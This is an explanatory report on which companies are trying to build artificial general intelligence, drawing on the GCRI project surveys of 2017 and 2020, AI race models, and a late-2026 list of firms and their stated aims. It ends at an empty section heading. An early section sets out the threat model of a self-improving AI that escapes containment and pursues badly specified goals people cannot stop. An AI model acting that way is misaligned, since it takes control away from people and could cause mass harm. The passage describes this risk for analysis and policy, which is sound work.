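# Companies building artificial general intelligence and what they say about catastrophic risk

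## What is being counted, and why

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, whereas most AI handles a single kind of task. Dozens of organisations have said they are trying to build it, from university groups with a few staff to some of the largest companies in the world. Many researchers, and some of the people who run these companies, think AGI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Others think the fear is mistaken or premature. Some of the organisations pay staff to work on the danger, some only mention it, some dismiss it, and many have published nothing about it.

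The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to humanity, has tried twice, in 2017 and 2020, to list every such organisation and record its position.

### AGI, superintelligence and catastrophe

The definition of AGI above is GCRI's. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum explain it in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) by contrast with Deep Blue, a narrow AI that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. Generality is separate from skill, though people often confuse the two. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (the programs behind chatbots), which were general but barely articulate.

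Superintelligence is AI that is much more capable than humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests the gap could be as wide as the one between humans and frogs. In the usual account of how superintelligence might arrive, an AI improves its own design, the improved version does the same, and so on.

Companies use the term "AGI" differently. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses it to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected one within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI,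 he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Counting AGI projects doesn't require resolving these disagreements, because projects are counted by what an organisation is trying to do, whether or not it has succeeded.

Catastrophic risk here means the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The core argument that AGI could do this starts with an AI that out-thinks people in every domain, including AI research and strategy. Such an AI could make itself even more capable, and people might be unable to stop it from pursuing whatever goals it had. If its builders had got those goals even somewhat wrong, the results could be terrible for everyone else, even if the AI bore no one ill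 will.

That argument requires six conditions to hold, according to Barrett and Baum's 2017 risk model, as summarised by Fitzgerald and colleagues. Superintelligence must be possible, and someone must build the first self-improving AI. Attempts to contain it and to give it safe goals must both fail. The AI must not arrive at safe goals on its own or be deterred by humans or other machines. Sceptics tend to reject one of these conditions. Some hold that no machine will ever outsmart humanity. Others accept that one could, but expect ordinary care in training to produce safe goals. A third group considers the scenario too unlikely or too distant to deserve attention.

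Loss of control is also only one possible cause of disaster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists malicious use, competitive races and organisational carelessness alongside "rogue" AIs.

### Projects and host firms

An AGI project is a team or organisation that says it is trying to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, or that does research to that end. The host firm is the company that owns or houses the project. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, and the project, now called Google DeepMind, is part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet also sells advertising, runs YouTube and rents out computing power, and many of its shareholders presumably care more about those businesses than about AGI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has no parent company and its business is building advanced AI, so the project and the firm are the same.

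A safety paper by researchers at Google DeepMind is evidence about the AGI project, while a passage in Alphabet's annual report is evidence about the parent company. When Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded what each project wanted AGI for, they counted only statements by the project and its team members, not those by the parent organisation. That is a reasonable way to describe a project, but it leaves out what the people who control its budget have said.

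### Why the number of projects matters

The main theoretical reason to count projects comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where a team can go faster by skimping on safety.

Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better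 than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. (The authors thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013.) A team that slightly reduces its safety gains a slightly better chance of winning. It also raises the chance of disaster slightly, but only in the races it would have won anyway, which is one in n if there are n teams. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its safety level, each team chooses a level of μ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1.

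When μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each pick a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so the danger of its own AI weighs less in its decision, while the benefit of a small edge over the others is as large as before. Enmity also raises the risk. Halving it makes the two-team race completely safe and lowers the five-team risk to 60%.

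How close the teams are matters once they can see one another's capabilities. The most capable team then wins for certain, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If e is 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 gives 70%. With a lead of 0.3, the front-runner has to cut its safety to 0.3, because only then would the runner-up have to abandon safety altogether to draw level, which would gain it nothing.

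Fitzgerald and colleagues took several of their research questions from these results. They counted projects because the number of teams matters. They recorded each project's goals partly because teams that want different things from AGI have more reason to fear each other's success. They estimated each project's size as a proxy for its capability, but warned that size could be misleading.

The model's finding that extra teams raise the risk has an exception. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting, extra teams lower the risk. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. The model is also limited because it is a single-shot game, so no team can see a rival slow down and respond.

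Later work supports the point that the number of firms matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, a more fragmented industry puts a larger share of its total resources into speed. Past a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects a net loss from reaching AGI. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

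There is also limited evidence from human behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put 338 people in paired races where an unsafe move gained players 1.5 steps instead of 1 but added to their own risk of a setback. The results supported neither of the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and people's general appetite for risk did not predict their play. The clearest finding came from an analysis they devised afterwards, in which players were more likely to choose the unsafe move when their opponent had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because the main effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment also modelled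 a setback to one player, which is very different from a disaster that affects everyone.

### Why attitudes matter

Counting the teams doesn't show whether they believe in the danger, which, based on the newer models, could matter as much as the number of rivals.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this would be better for the world. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange and models two firms that can each eventually see whether the other has stopped. In one version, each firm would like to stop if its rival does, but suspects the rival might be a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster arrives, even when both are willing to stop. If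 they trust each other enough, they are very unlikely to race forever. A firm's public position on catastrophic risk is one of the few pieces of evidence its rivals have about whether it would stop.

The size of the danger also affects whether firms race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a second paper by the same two economists, models firms that can speed up or slow down at will while safety research advances at a steady pace. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, holding back becomes the stable outcome even without government involvement. Both firms in the model know how large the danger is. Real firms have to act on what they believe about it, and managers who think it is imaginary will behave as though it were low, even if it is high. This is probably the best argument for recording attitudes alongside numbers.

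The two generations of models give different results on whether knowing a rival's capabilities reduces risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The results differ largely because a team in the earlier model can use what it learns only to decide how much to skimp on safety, while a firm in the later model can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too.

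What a company says is an imperfect guide to what it believes, and even a sincere warning about AGI can be convenient for the company. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that a firm calling for industry-wide rules may simply want relief from the pressure to keep up, rather than be acting out of public-minded restraint.

Regulators have a more practical use for a list, because they need to know whom a rule would cover. Review boards like those that vet experiments on human subjects might work for AGI research at universities but have no effect on private companies. A national law covers only projects within its jurisdiction, and a treaty that leaves out a country gives dangerous projects a reason to move there.

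### The two surveys

Seth Baum, GCRI's executive director, compiled the first list alone. His November 2017 working paper, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, identified 45 projects. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum updated the list in 2020 with a wider search and found 72.

Baum drew on eleven earlier surveys of the field, but those covered only technical questions about how a system works, how far it has progressed and whether the approach looks promising. They picked out notable examples without trying to list every project, and contained very little about which countries had AGI projects, who paid for them or whether anyone involved worried about safety. Baum set out to find every active project and recorded seven things about each, including its type of institution, country, goals, size and engagement with safety, which ranged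 from active work to outright dismissal.

GCRI collected most of the data for the second survey between June and September 2020. That is a long time ago in this field, so three questions are open again in late 2026: which firms are now trying to build AGI, what they say about the chance that it ends in catastrophe, and whether a project and the firm that owns it say the same thing. Baum raised the last question in 2018, using the oil company ExxonMobil as a comparison.

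## Finding and counting the projects

No register of AGI projects exists, so Baum spent several months building his list from what the projects and their observers had published. He and the 2020 team both gathered every candidate they could find, dropped those that seemed inactive, and then decided which of the rest were really trying to build AGI. Their choices at each step affected the total, but where they searched explains most of the difference between 45 projects and 72.

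### Where to look

Baum began with the small research field of AGI, which has its own society, journal and conference series. He went through eight years of the journal and seven years of conference proceedings, plus the eleven technical surveys and two lists of AGI projects that he found online. He also ran keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar, added the projects he already knew about, and followed leads from everything he had read.

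These are good places to find university groups, which have to publish, but much worse for finding a start-up with four employees and no interest in journals. To get a fuller list, Fitzgerald and colleagues updated Baum's searches and added three sources: Crunchbase (a directory of companies), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They also sent a draft to selected colleagues and asked them to name projects it had missed.

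The 2020 list has 39 projects that were not on Baum's. New sources supplied 26 of them, with 14 from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader. The kinds of search Baum had used turned up the other 13.

### Three years of activity

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active if it had made any public update within a three-year window, which was 2018 to 2020 for the new list and 2015 to 2017 for the 2017 list. A research paper, a blog post or a change to the website was enough. The update didn't have to report progress on AGI, because a company might do its research in private and keep only its website current.

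The 2020 list includes projects that had already ended. Uber closed Uber AI Labs in 2020, when it cut 3,000 jobs during the pandemic, but the lab is still among the 72 projects listed. The list also includes Astrum, a Canadian start-up that aimed to achieve AGI within a decade. Its founder had taken a job at another company, possibly leaving Astrum with no full-time staff.

Even under this lenient test, 12 of Baum's 45 projects no longer qualified by 2020. Eleven seemed to be inactive, in several cases because the academic in charge had retired or moved to other work. Microsoft had bought the twelfth, the Montréal company Maluuba, and merged it into its own AI group.

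### What counts as trying to build AGI

A project could qualify through its research alone, even if its researchers didn't call it an AGI project. Many researchers avoid the term "AGI". Some build "cognitive architectures", which are computer models of how the parts of a mind fit together. Others simulate brains, and Fitzgerald and colleagues treat a simulated brain as a type of AGI.

Work that might only help someone else build AGI didn't qualify. That ruled out IBM's and Intel's brain-inspired chips. It also ruled out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe but was not trying to build it.

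Some of these decisions could easily have gone the other way. The survey includes Blue Brain, a Swiss project whose stated goal was to simulate a mouse brain, and the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium with the same founder. It excludes the BRAIN Initiative in the United States on the grounds that it does basic neuroscience. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project are among the four largest projects in the survey, so a stricter researcher could halve the number of large AGI projects by reclassifying them.

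Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the boundary of the field as fuzzy and accept that others could produce a different list from the same material. To let readers check their judgement, they explain why they left out each of 69 other notable projects. Most of those were inactive, and many were not working on AGI.

What counts as one project also varies. Google's entry is DeepMind, Facebook's is a single research project named CommAI, and Microsoft's is a laboratory with more than 100 researchers, many of them working on other things. Some entries are closely related. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran two projects. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues treats every team as a separate competitor, but two projects with the same leader are hardly racing each other, so 72 is probably too high a number to use in that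 model. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw the links between projects as a hopeful sign that parts of the field were cooperating, although the projects they had newly found tended to have fewer links.

### The deep-learning rule

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, made counting AGI projects especially difficult. Work on it had grown rapidly by 2020, and some experts thought researchers could extend it to AGI, while others thought it had basic limits and that AGI would need different algorithms.

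Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, unless a group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They did this partly because there were far too many such groups to examine one by one, and partly because they worried that deep learning would dominate the survey, which would then show only that a lot of people do deep learning.

The rule split Google in two. DeepMind stayed in because it openly aimed at general AI. Google Brain, another of the company's AI research groups, was out because it mostly did machine learning, even though its researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI. (Google merged the two in 2023.)

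In hindsight, selecting projects by their stated goals had a significant drawback. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that the field would look substantially different if AGI could come from deep learning, and deep learning has since produced the language models behind Claude, GPT and Gemini. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two most important deep-learning groups on the list, were included because of what they said about their goals. A company doing very similar research without mentioning AGI would have been left out, though it could have qualified by adding a sentence about AGI to its website.

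The research group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, claimed in 2018 to be working on AGI. By 2020 AGI no longer seemed to be a significant theme there, but Baidu stayed on the list because the claim fell inside the three-year window.

### How much the field grew

Most of the increase from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 came from projects that the first count had missed. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 24 of their 39 newly discovered projects were already active in 2017, as was BasicAI, a small project that had stopped by 2020. Adding those 25 to Baum's 45 gives 70 projects in 2017.

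Fitzgerald and colleagues found that 57 of those 70 projects were still active in 2020, and that 15 new ones had started. By this count, the field grew by only two projects. The other 25 in the apparent rise of 27 already existed but had been missed in the earlier count.

The table shows the same three counts by type of institution. A few projects belong to two types, so the rows add up to more than the totals. All three columns use the 2020 rules for classifying institutions.

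| Type of institution | 2017, original list | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Company with public shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **All projects** | **45** | **70** | **72** |

Comparing the two published lists directly is most misleading for private companies. Their number rises from 11 to 39, but the recount shows that 32 were already active in 2017. Better searching therefore accounts for 21 of the increase of 28, and change since 2017 accounts for only 7.

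That 7 is a net figure. Eight private companies became active after 2017, and OpenAI and SingularityNET, which had both been nonprofits, added for-profit arms. These additions were partly offset by two private companies' projects that became inactive and by Uber, which moved to a different row of the table when it went public in 2019.

The real growth also looks larger because six of the companies in the 2017 recount had no public website until 2018 or later. They may have been keeping their work secret, or just been slow to set up a site. Either way, Baum could not have found them in 2017, however widely he searched. The 2020 team knew about them only because their later websites, or other records, gave an earlier starting date.

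The 2020 count lacks this benefit of hindsight, so the 72 don't include any company that was working on AGI in 2020 but hadn't yet told anyone. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest there may have been about six of these too, and warn that the difference affects comparisons between the two years.

A fairer comparison would include only the projects that were publicly visible at the time. Removing the six hidden companies from the recount leaves 64 projects in 2017, against 72 in 2020. The number of private companies rises from 26 to 39. Time therefore accounts for 13 of the additional private companies and wider searching for 15, rather than 7 and 21. Wider searching still explains more than half of the apparent increase.

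Both versions depend on the recount being accurate. The recount used Crunchbase and GitHub as they were in 2020, so it would have missed any project that had deleted its profile since 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because profiles on both sites tend to stay up after a project ends.

The wider search added only one academic project to the 2017 total, presumably because the journals and conference papers Baum searched had already covered universities well. The fall from 21 to 15 academic projects is therefore probably real. Baum had also found almost twice as many academic projects as private companies, when private companies were already well ahead in number.

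The number of private companies may have increased because long-term AGI research had started to produce short-term profits, which would give companies a reason to keep investing and to resist restrictions. Fitzgerald and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that interest in every kind of AI grew over the same period, which could explain the increase just as well.

### The companies on the list

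Of the 72 projects, 45 were based wholly or partly in companies. Most of these projects were tiny. Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted projects by approximate number of full-time staff, using LinkedIn profiles where a project didn't publish a staff list. They adjusted for other signs of size, such as funding and publications. Where an organisation also did other work, they tried to measure only the part devoted to AGI.

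| Size (approximate full-time staff) | All projects | Company projects | Names of company projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5 or fewer) | 30 | 18 | AGI Laboratory, Astrum, Brain Simulator II, Brain2Bot, Cognitive Science & Solutions, DeepBrainz, Fairy Tale AGI Solutions, M3-CLIC, Mauhn, Monad, Olbrain, Omega, Optimizing Mind, ORBAI, Prome, Susaro, True Brain Computing, Xephor Solutions |
| Small-medium (5 to 15) | 23 | 14 | AGi3, AIBrain, Apollo Program for AGI, Baidu Research, Cerenaut Research, Core AI, Curious AI, HTM (Numenta), Intelligent Artifacts, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace, New Sapience, Nigel (Kimera), Tencent AI Lab |
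| Medium (15 to 30) | 13 | 9 | CommAI (Facebook), Cyc, GoodAI, Graphen, NNAISENSE, Sanctuary AI, SingularityNET, Soar, Uber AI Labs |
| Medium-large (30 to 50) | 2 | 2 | Microsoft Research AI, Vicarious |
| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 2 | DeepMind (Google), OpenAI |

Thirty-two of the 45 company projects are in the two smallest size groups, but their ambitions were large. ORBAI, an American start-up with a handful of people, intended to reach AGI by 2025. Kimera, a company in Oregon, announced in 2016 that its personal assistant, Nigel, was the first AGI ready for commercial use. Claims like these were enough to put a project on the list, even if no one else believed them.

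The largest projects had more than 100 full-time staff, while some of the smallest were one person's hobby. Of the 39 projects that were new in 2020, 37 were small or small-medium. Baum's first survey had apparently included every large project active in 2017 and every medium one except Graphen, an American company founded that year. If large groups do most of the important work, which seems likely, the first survey covered most of what mattered despite its omissions.

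Staff numbers can be misleading, though, when a small project has a rich owner. Baidu and Tencent appear in the same row as start-ups with a dozen employees, because little of their work seemed to be about AGI. In 2017, Baum had described all the Chinese projects as small but added that some belonged to organisations with the resources to expand quickly.

Six very large technology firms had a project on the 2020 list: Baidu, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Uber. The evidence for these projects varies a lot. Google's DeepMind said it worked from the premise that AI needs to be general. Microsoft described its laboratory as pursuing a more general and flexible AI, and in 2019 it invested $1 billion in OpenAI explicitly to develop AGI. Facebook's CommAI aimed at "general-purpose artificial agents" that would help people in their daily lives. In 2016, Uber bought a start-up based on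 cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's ideas for AGI.

Tencent's inclusion is the most doubtful. Its AI laboratory's website didn't list AGI among its research interests. Tencent is included because in 2019 its software beat top players at a popular Chinese video game, and the company said this would eventually help it move towards AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found none. They thought this notable, given how much money these companies had. They did not rule out a project at Apple, which has a reputation for secrecy and published very little about its AI research. Salesforce's chief scientist had publicly expressed interest in AGI, but they found no sign that the company was working on it.

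A list of projects also doesn't count companies as hosts if they only support someone else's AGI research, even when that support is essential. No one could find an AGI project run by Amazon, for example, but the company had donated computing resources to OpenAI.

### Missing projects and empty labels

Both surveys describe their totals as lower bounds. One reason is that Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English. Of the 72 projects, they placed 32 in the United States and 5 in China. They placed none in Germany or Israel, although both countries are important centres of technology and took part in projects led from elsewhere. Some of that imbalance is surely real, but an English-only search can't show how much.

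The team could still find a project working in another language if it used an international site. He4o, a Chinese project, had a page on GitHub, which the team read with Google Translate. A company that published only in Chinese, on Chinese websites, would have been much harder to find.

The survey relied on public documents, so it also could not detect projects that were deliberately kept secret. Nine of the 72 projects had some connection to a military, mostly through funding for basic research, and none appeared to be part of a major strategic effort to build AGI. But a government with such a programme would have good reason to hide it.

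The method can also let in projects that don't belong. Besides the 72, Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded 39 entries that used the AGI label, or a similar one, but showed little or no sign of AGI work. (These are not the 39 new projects; the matching number is a coincidence.) Few were organisations in any real sense. Thirty-one were collections of code or documents on GitHub, many put there by a single person. One entry was a checkers program, and another was a tool for handling dates and times.

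The rest were mostly companies. Three had Crunchbase profiles advertising AGI but no working website. Medsis, a medical technology company, mentioned AGI in its Crunchbase profile but not on its own site. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that some of these companies used the term loosely to attract attention, though they accept that a few may have been doing real AGI research without publicizing it.

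The team left all 39 out of the total, but they differ little from the smallest projects on the main list. One of the 72, NDEYSS, was a GitHub project with no institution behind it and the eventual goal of creating a race of digital beings. Calling 72 a "lower bound" is therefore a little too confident. The searches surely missed some real projects, but a stricter definition of a project could also push the total well below 72.

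## Which firms are trying to build AGI in late 2026

At least 14 well-funded companies say they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence and do the research themselves. Eight more either state that goal or do the research, but not both. One of the eight is Anthropic, which describes its purpose without the term "AGI". Its models are among the most capable in the world, and it is one of the firms most likely to build AGI, but a survey that included only companies that use the term would omit it.

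These 22 firms are large technology companies and prominent model developers, including five start-ups founded since 2024 that have each raised at least $1 billion. The list is incomplete, and searching Crunchbase and GitHub again would surely turn up many small companies, as it did in 2020.

### A strict test and a loose test

To pass the strict test, a firm's leaders must have said that it aims to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, and the firm must do substantial research of its own toward that goal. The test is close to GCRI's 2020 rule for deep-learning groups.

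The loose test requires only one of the conditions. It covers companies that train broadly capable AI but avoid the word "AGI", and companies that talk about superintelligence but leave most of the work to others.

| Firm | AI project or group | Stated aim | Ownership | Country | Test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Same as firm | AGI that benefits everyone, including "a personal AGI" for each person (June 2026) | Private, under a nonprofit's control | US | Strict |
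| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Make Gemini the first AGI (May 2025) | Public shares | UK and US | Strict |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone (July 2025) | Public shares | US | Strict |
| Microsoft | MAI Superintelligence Team | "Humanist superintelligence" (November 2025) | Public shares | US | Strict |
| SpaceX | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | A "good AGI" that tries to understand the universe (July 2023) | Public shares since June 2026 | US | Strict |
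| Safe Superintelligence | Same as firm | Safe superintelligence as its only product (June 2024) | Private | US and Israel | Strict |
| Reflection AI | Same as firm | Superintelligent autonomous systems, starting with coding (March 2025) | Private | US | Strict |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Same as firm | A superintelligence that learns from its own experience (2026) | Private | UK | Strict |
| Alibaba | Qwen | AGI, then superintelligence (September 2025) | Public shares | China | Strict |
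| ByteDance | Seed | Long-term research towards AGI (January 2025) | Private | China | Strict |
| DeepSeek | Same as firm | AGI (July 2024) | Private | China | Strict |
| Moonshot | Same as firm | AGI (2024) | Private | China | Strict |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Same as firm | AGI (January 2026) | Public shares since January 2026 | China | Strict |
| MiniMax | Same as firm | AGI (January 2026) | Public shares since January 2026 | China | Strict |
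| Anthropic | Same as firm | "Advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit (October 2026) | Public shares since November 2026 | US | Loose |
| Amazon | Amazon AGI | AI agents that can do anything a person does on a computer (2025) | Public shares | US | Loose |
| Thinking Machines | Same as firm | AI that is easier to understand, customise and use widely (February 2025) | Private | US | Loose |
| Mistral | Same as firm | Useful models; its head rejects the idea of AGI (April 2024) | Private | France | Loose |
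| AMI Labs | Same as firm | AI that understands the physical world; its founder rejects the term "AGI" (2026) | Private | France | Loose |
| SoftBank | Mainly its stake in OpenAI | Superintelligence (June 2024) | Public shares | Japan | Loose |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | General-purpose models, with no clear AGI goal | Public shares | China | Loose |
| Baidu | ERNIE | General-purpose models; its head put AGI more than ten years away (May 2024) | Public shares | China | Loose |

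Several of these statements date from 2025 or earlier, and the firms may have changed their aims or their owners since.

### The firms that say it openly

OpenAI is the clearest case of a firm trying to build AGI. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), set the company three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy, and give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. The company restated the goal of an automated researcher that September in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026).

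At Google's developer conference in May 2025, co-founder Sergey Brin, speaking beside Demis Hassabis, said the company fully intended Gemini to be the first AGI.

Other firms now prefer the word "superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta wanted to build general intelligence. By July 2025 he was promising personal superintelligence and had set up a new laboratory called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

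Microsoft started later because its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own until 28 October 2025, when the two companies lifted the restriction. Nine days later Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team. He described its goal as a "humanist" superintelligence that would serve people and stay within limits.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded two of the newer start-ups, Reflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence. Ineffable Intelligence's founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo.

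The Chinese firms are at least as direct about pursuing AGI as the American ones. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main goal in AI, and in September he called it only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Z.ai and MiniMax both presented themselves to investors as working towards AGI when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

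### The firms that avoid the word

Anthropic's leaders avoid the term "AGI." Dario Amodei wrote in an October 2024 essay that it was imprecise and had too many science fiction associations, and he proposed "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Such a system would be an AGI by GCRI's definition, and a very capable one.

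Anthropic's legal documents are vaguer. Willison (2026), a software developer, found in the incorporation papers that Anthropic committed itself in 2021 to developing advanced AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". It later changed this to humanity's long-term benefit. The later purpose also appears on the opening page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US financial regulator before selling shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced the filing, it described itself as a safety and research company building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems". That description alone could also fit a company that makes office software more dependable.

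The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a business plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The literature on catastrophic risk usually treats self-improving AI as the route to superintelligence, so a company with this plan belongs on a list of AGI projects.

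Mistral more genuinely rejects the idea of AGI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. Yet Mistral trains general-purpose language models with much the same methods as its American rivals. Its opinion of the word would seem irrelevant if one of those models turned out to be an AGI.

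Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, objects on technical grounds. He thinks that human intelligence is itself specialised, so calling human-level AI "general" is a mistake. He also thinks that language models alone won't reach that level. AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", his preferred term. His company would fit among the projects of 2020, many of which also wanted to build human-like intelligence without the standard deep learning methods.

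Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. The company said at its launch that it wanted to make AI more "generally capable", which might mean AGI or just better software. Tencent is also a doubtful case, as it was in 2020. It hired a prominent OpenAI researcher, Yao Shunyu, as its chief AI scientist in 2025, but its executives talk mostly about what its models can do for games, advertising and cloud services.

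### AGI as a brand, a product and an investment

Amazon has had a group with "AGI" in its name since 2023, but the group's leaders have tended to describe a more modest goal. In 2025 David Luan, who then ran its San Francisco laboratory, defined AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they want to do on a computer. Such a model would be extremely valuable, but it might not be able to plan a military campaign or run a chemistry laboratory. Amazon passes the strict test if the group's name counts as a statement of aim. Otherwise, it passes only the loose test.

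OpenAI has used the term AGI in more than one way. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A "personal AGI" sounds closer to an assistant. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, Altman and Pachocki presented the change as a move from an all-knowing, prophetic intelligence to tools that people could use. Altman and Pachocki wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The change in tone does not make OpenAI's research much less ambitious, because an AI that can do an AI researcher's work would be far more capable than an assistant.

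SpaceX's stated mission does not mention AGI, although it took over a company founded to build it. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build what he called a good AGI, and in October 2025 he put the chance that its next model would be AGI at 10%. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI five months later (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). The mission in SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in NDTV Profit's *SpaceX IPO Opens Tomorrow*, is to make life multiplanetary, understand the true nature of the universe and "extend the light of consciousness to the stars". The second of these aims was xAI's own motto.

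SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to bring about superintelligence, which he expected to be 10,000 times smarter than people. This is the boldest stated aim on the list, but SoftBank has pursued it mostly by putting tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI. GCRI excludes companies that only support someone else's research, so SoftBank would not count under its rule.

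### How the count changes

Fourteen firms meet the strict test and 22 meet the loose one. The strict total rises to 15 if Anthropic is included because Amodei's "powerful AI" is treated as AGI, and to 16 if the name of Amazon's group is also accepted as evidence. These borderline decisions matter more than they did in 2020, when most of the doubtful cases were tiny, because Anthropic and Amazon are among the world's biggest spenders on AI.

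The strict list has six firms based in the United States, six in China, and two projects based in London, one of them American-owned. The Chinese share is much higher than in 2020, when Fitzgerald and colleagues found only two Chinese companies, Baidu and Tencent, neither of which now passes the strict test. Part of this change may come from the strict list including only large firms, since most of the small companies in the 2020 survey were outside China. Even so, a treaty or an informal agreement among American firms and their allies would have covered nearly every company on the 2020 list but would miss almost half of the strict list now.

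Choosing firms by ability rather than stated aim gives a different set again. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Seven pass the strict test. The other two, Anthropic and Mistral, would be hard for any label-based survey to classify. The index also leaves out Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence, both of which have explicitly said what they want to build.

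### Who controls them

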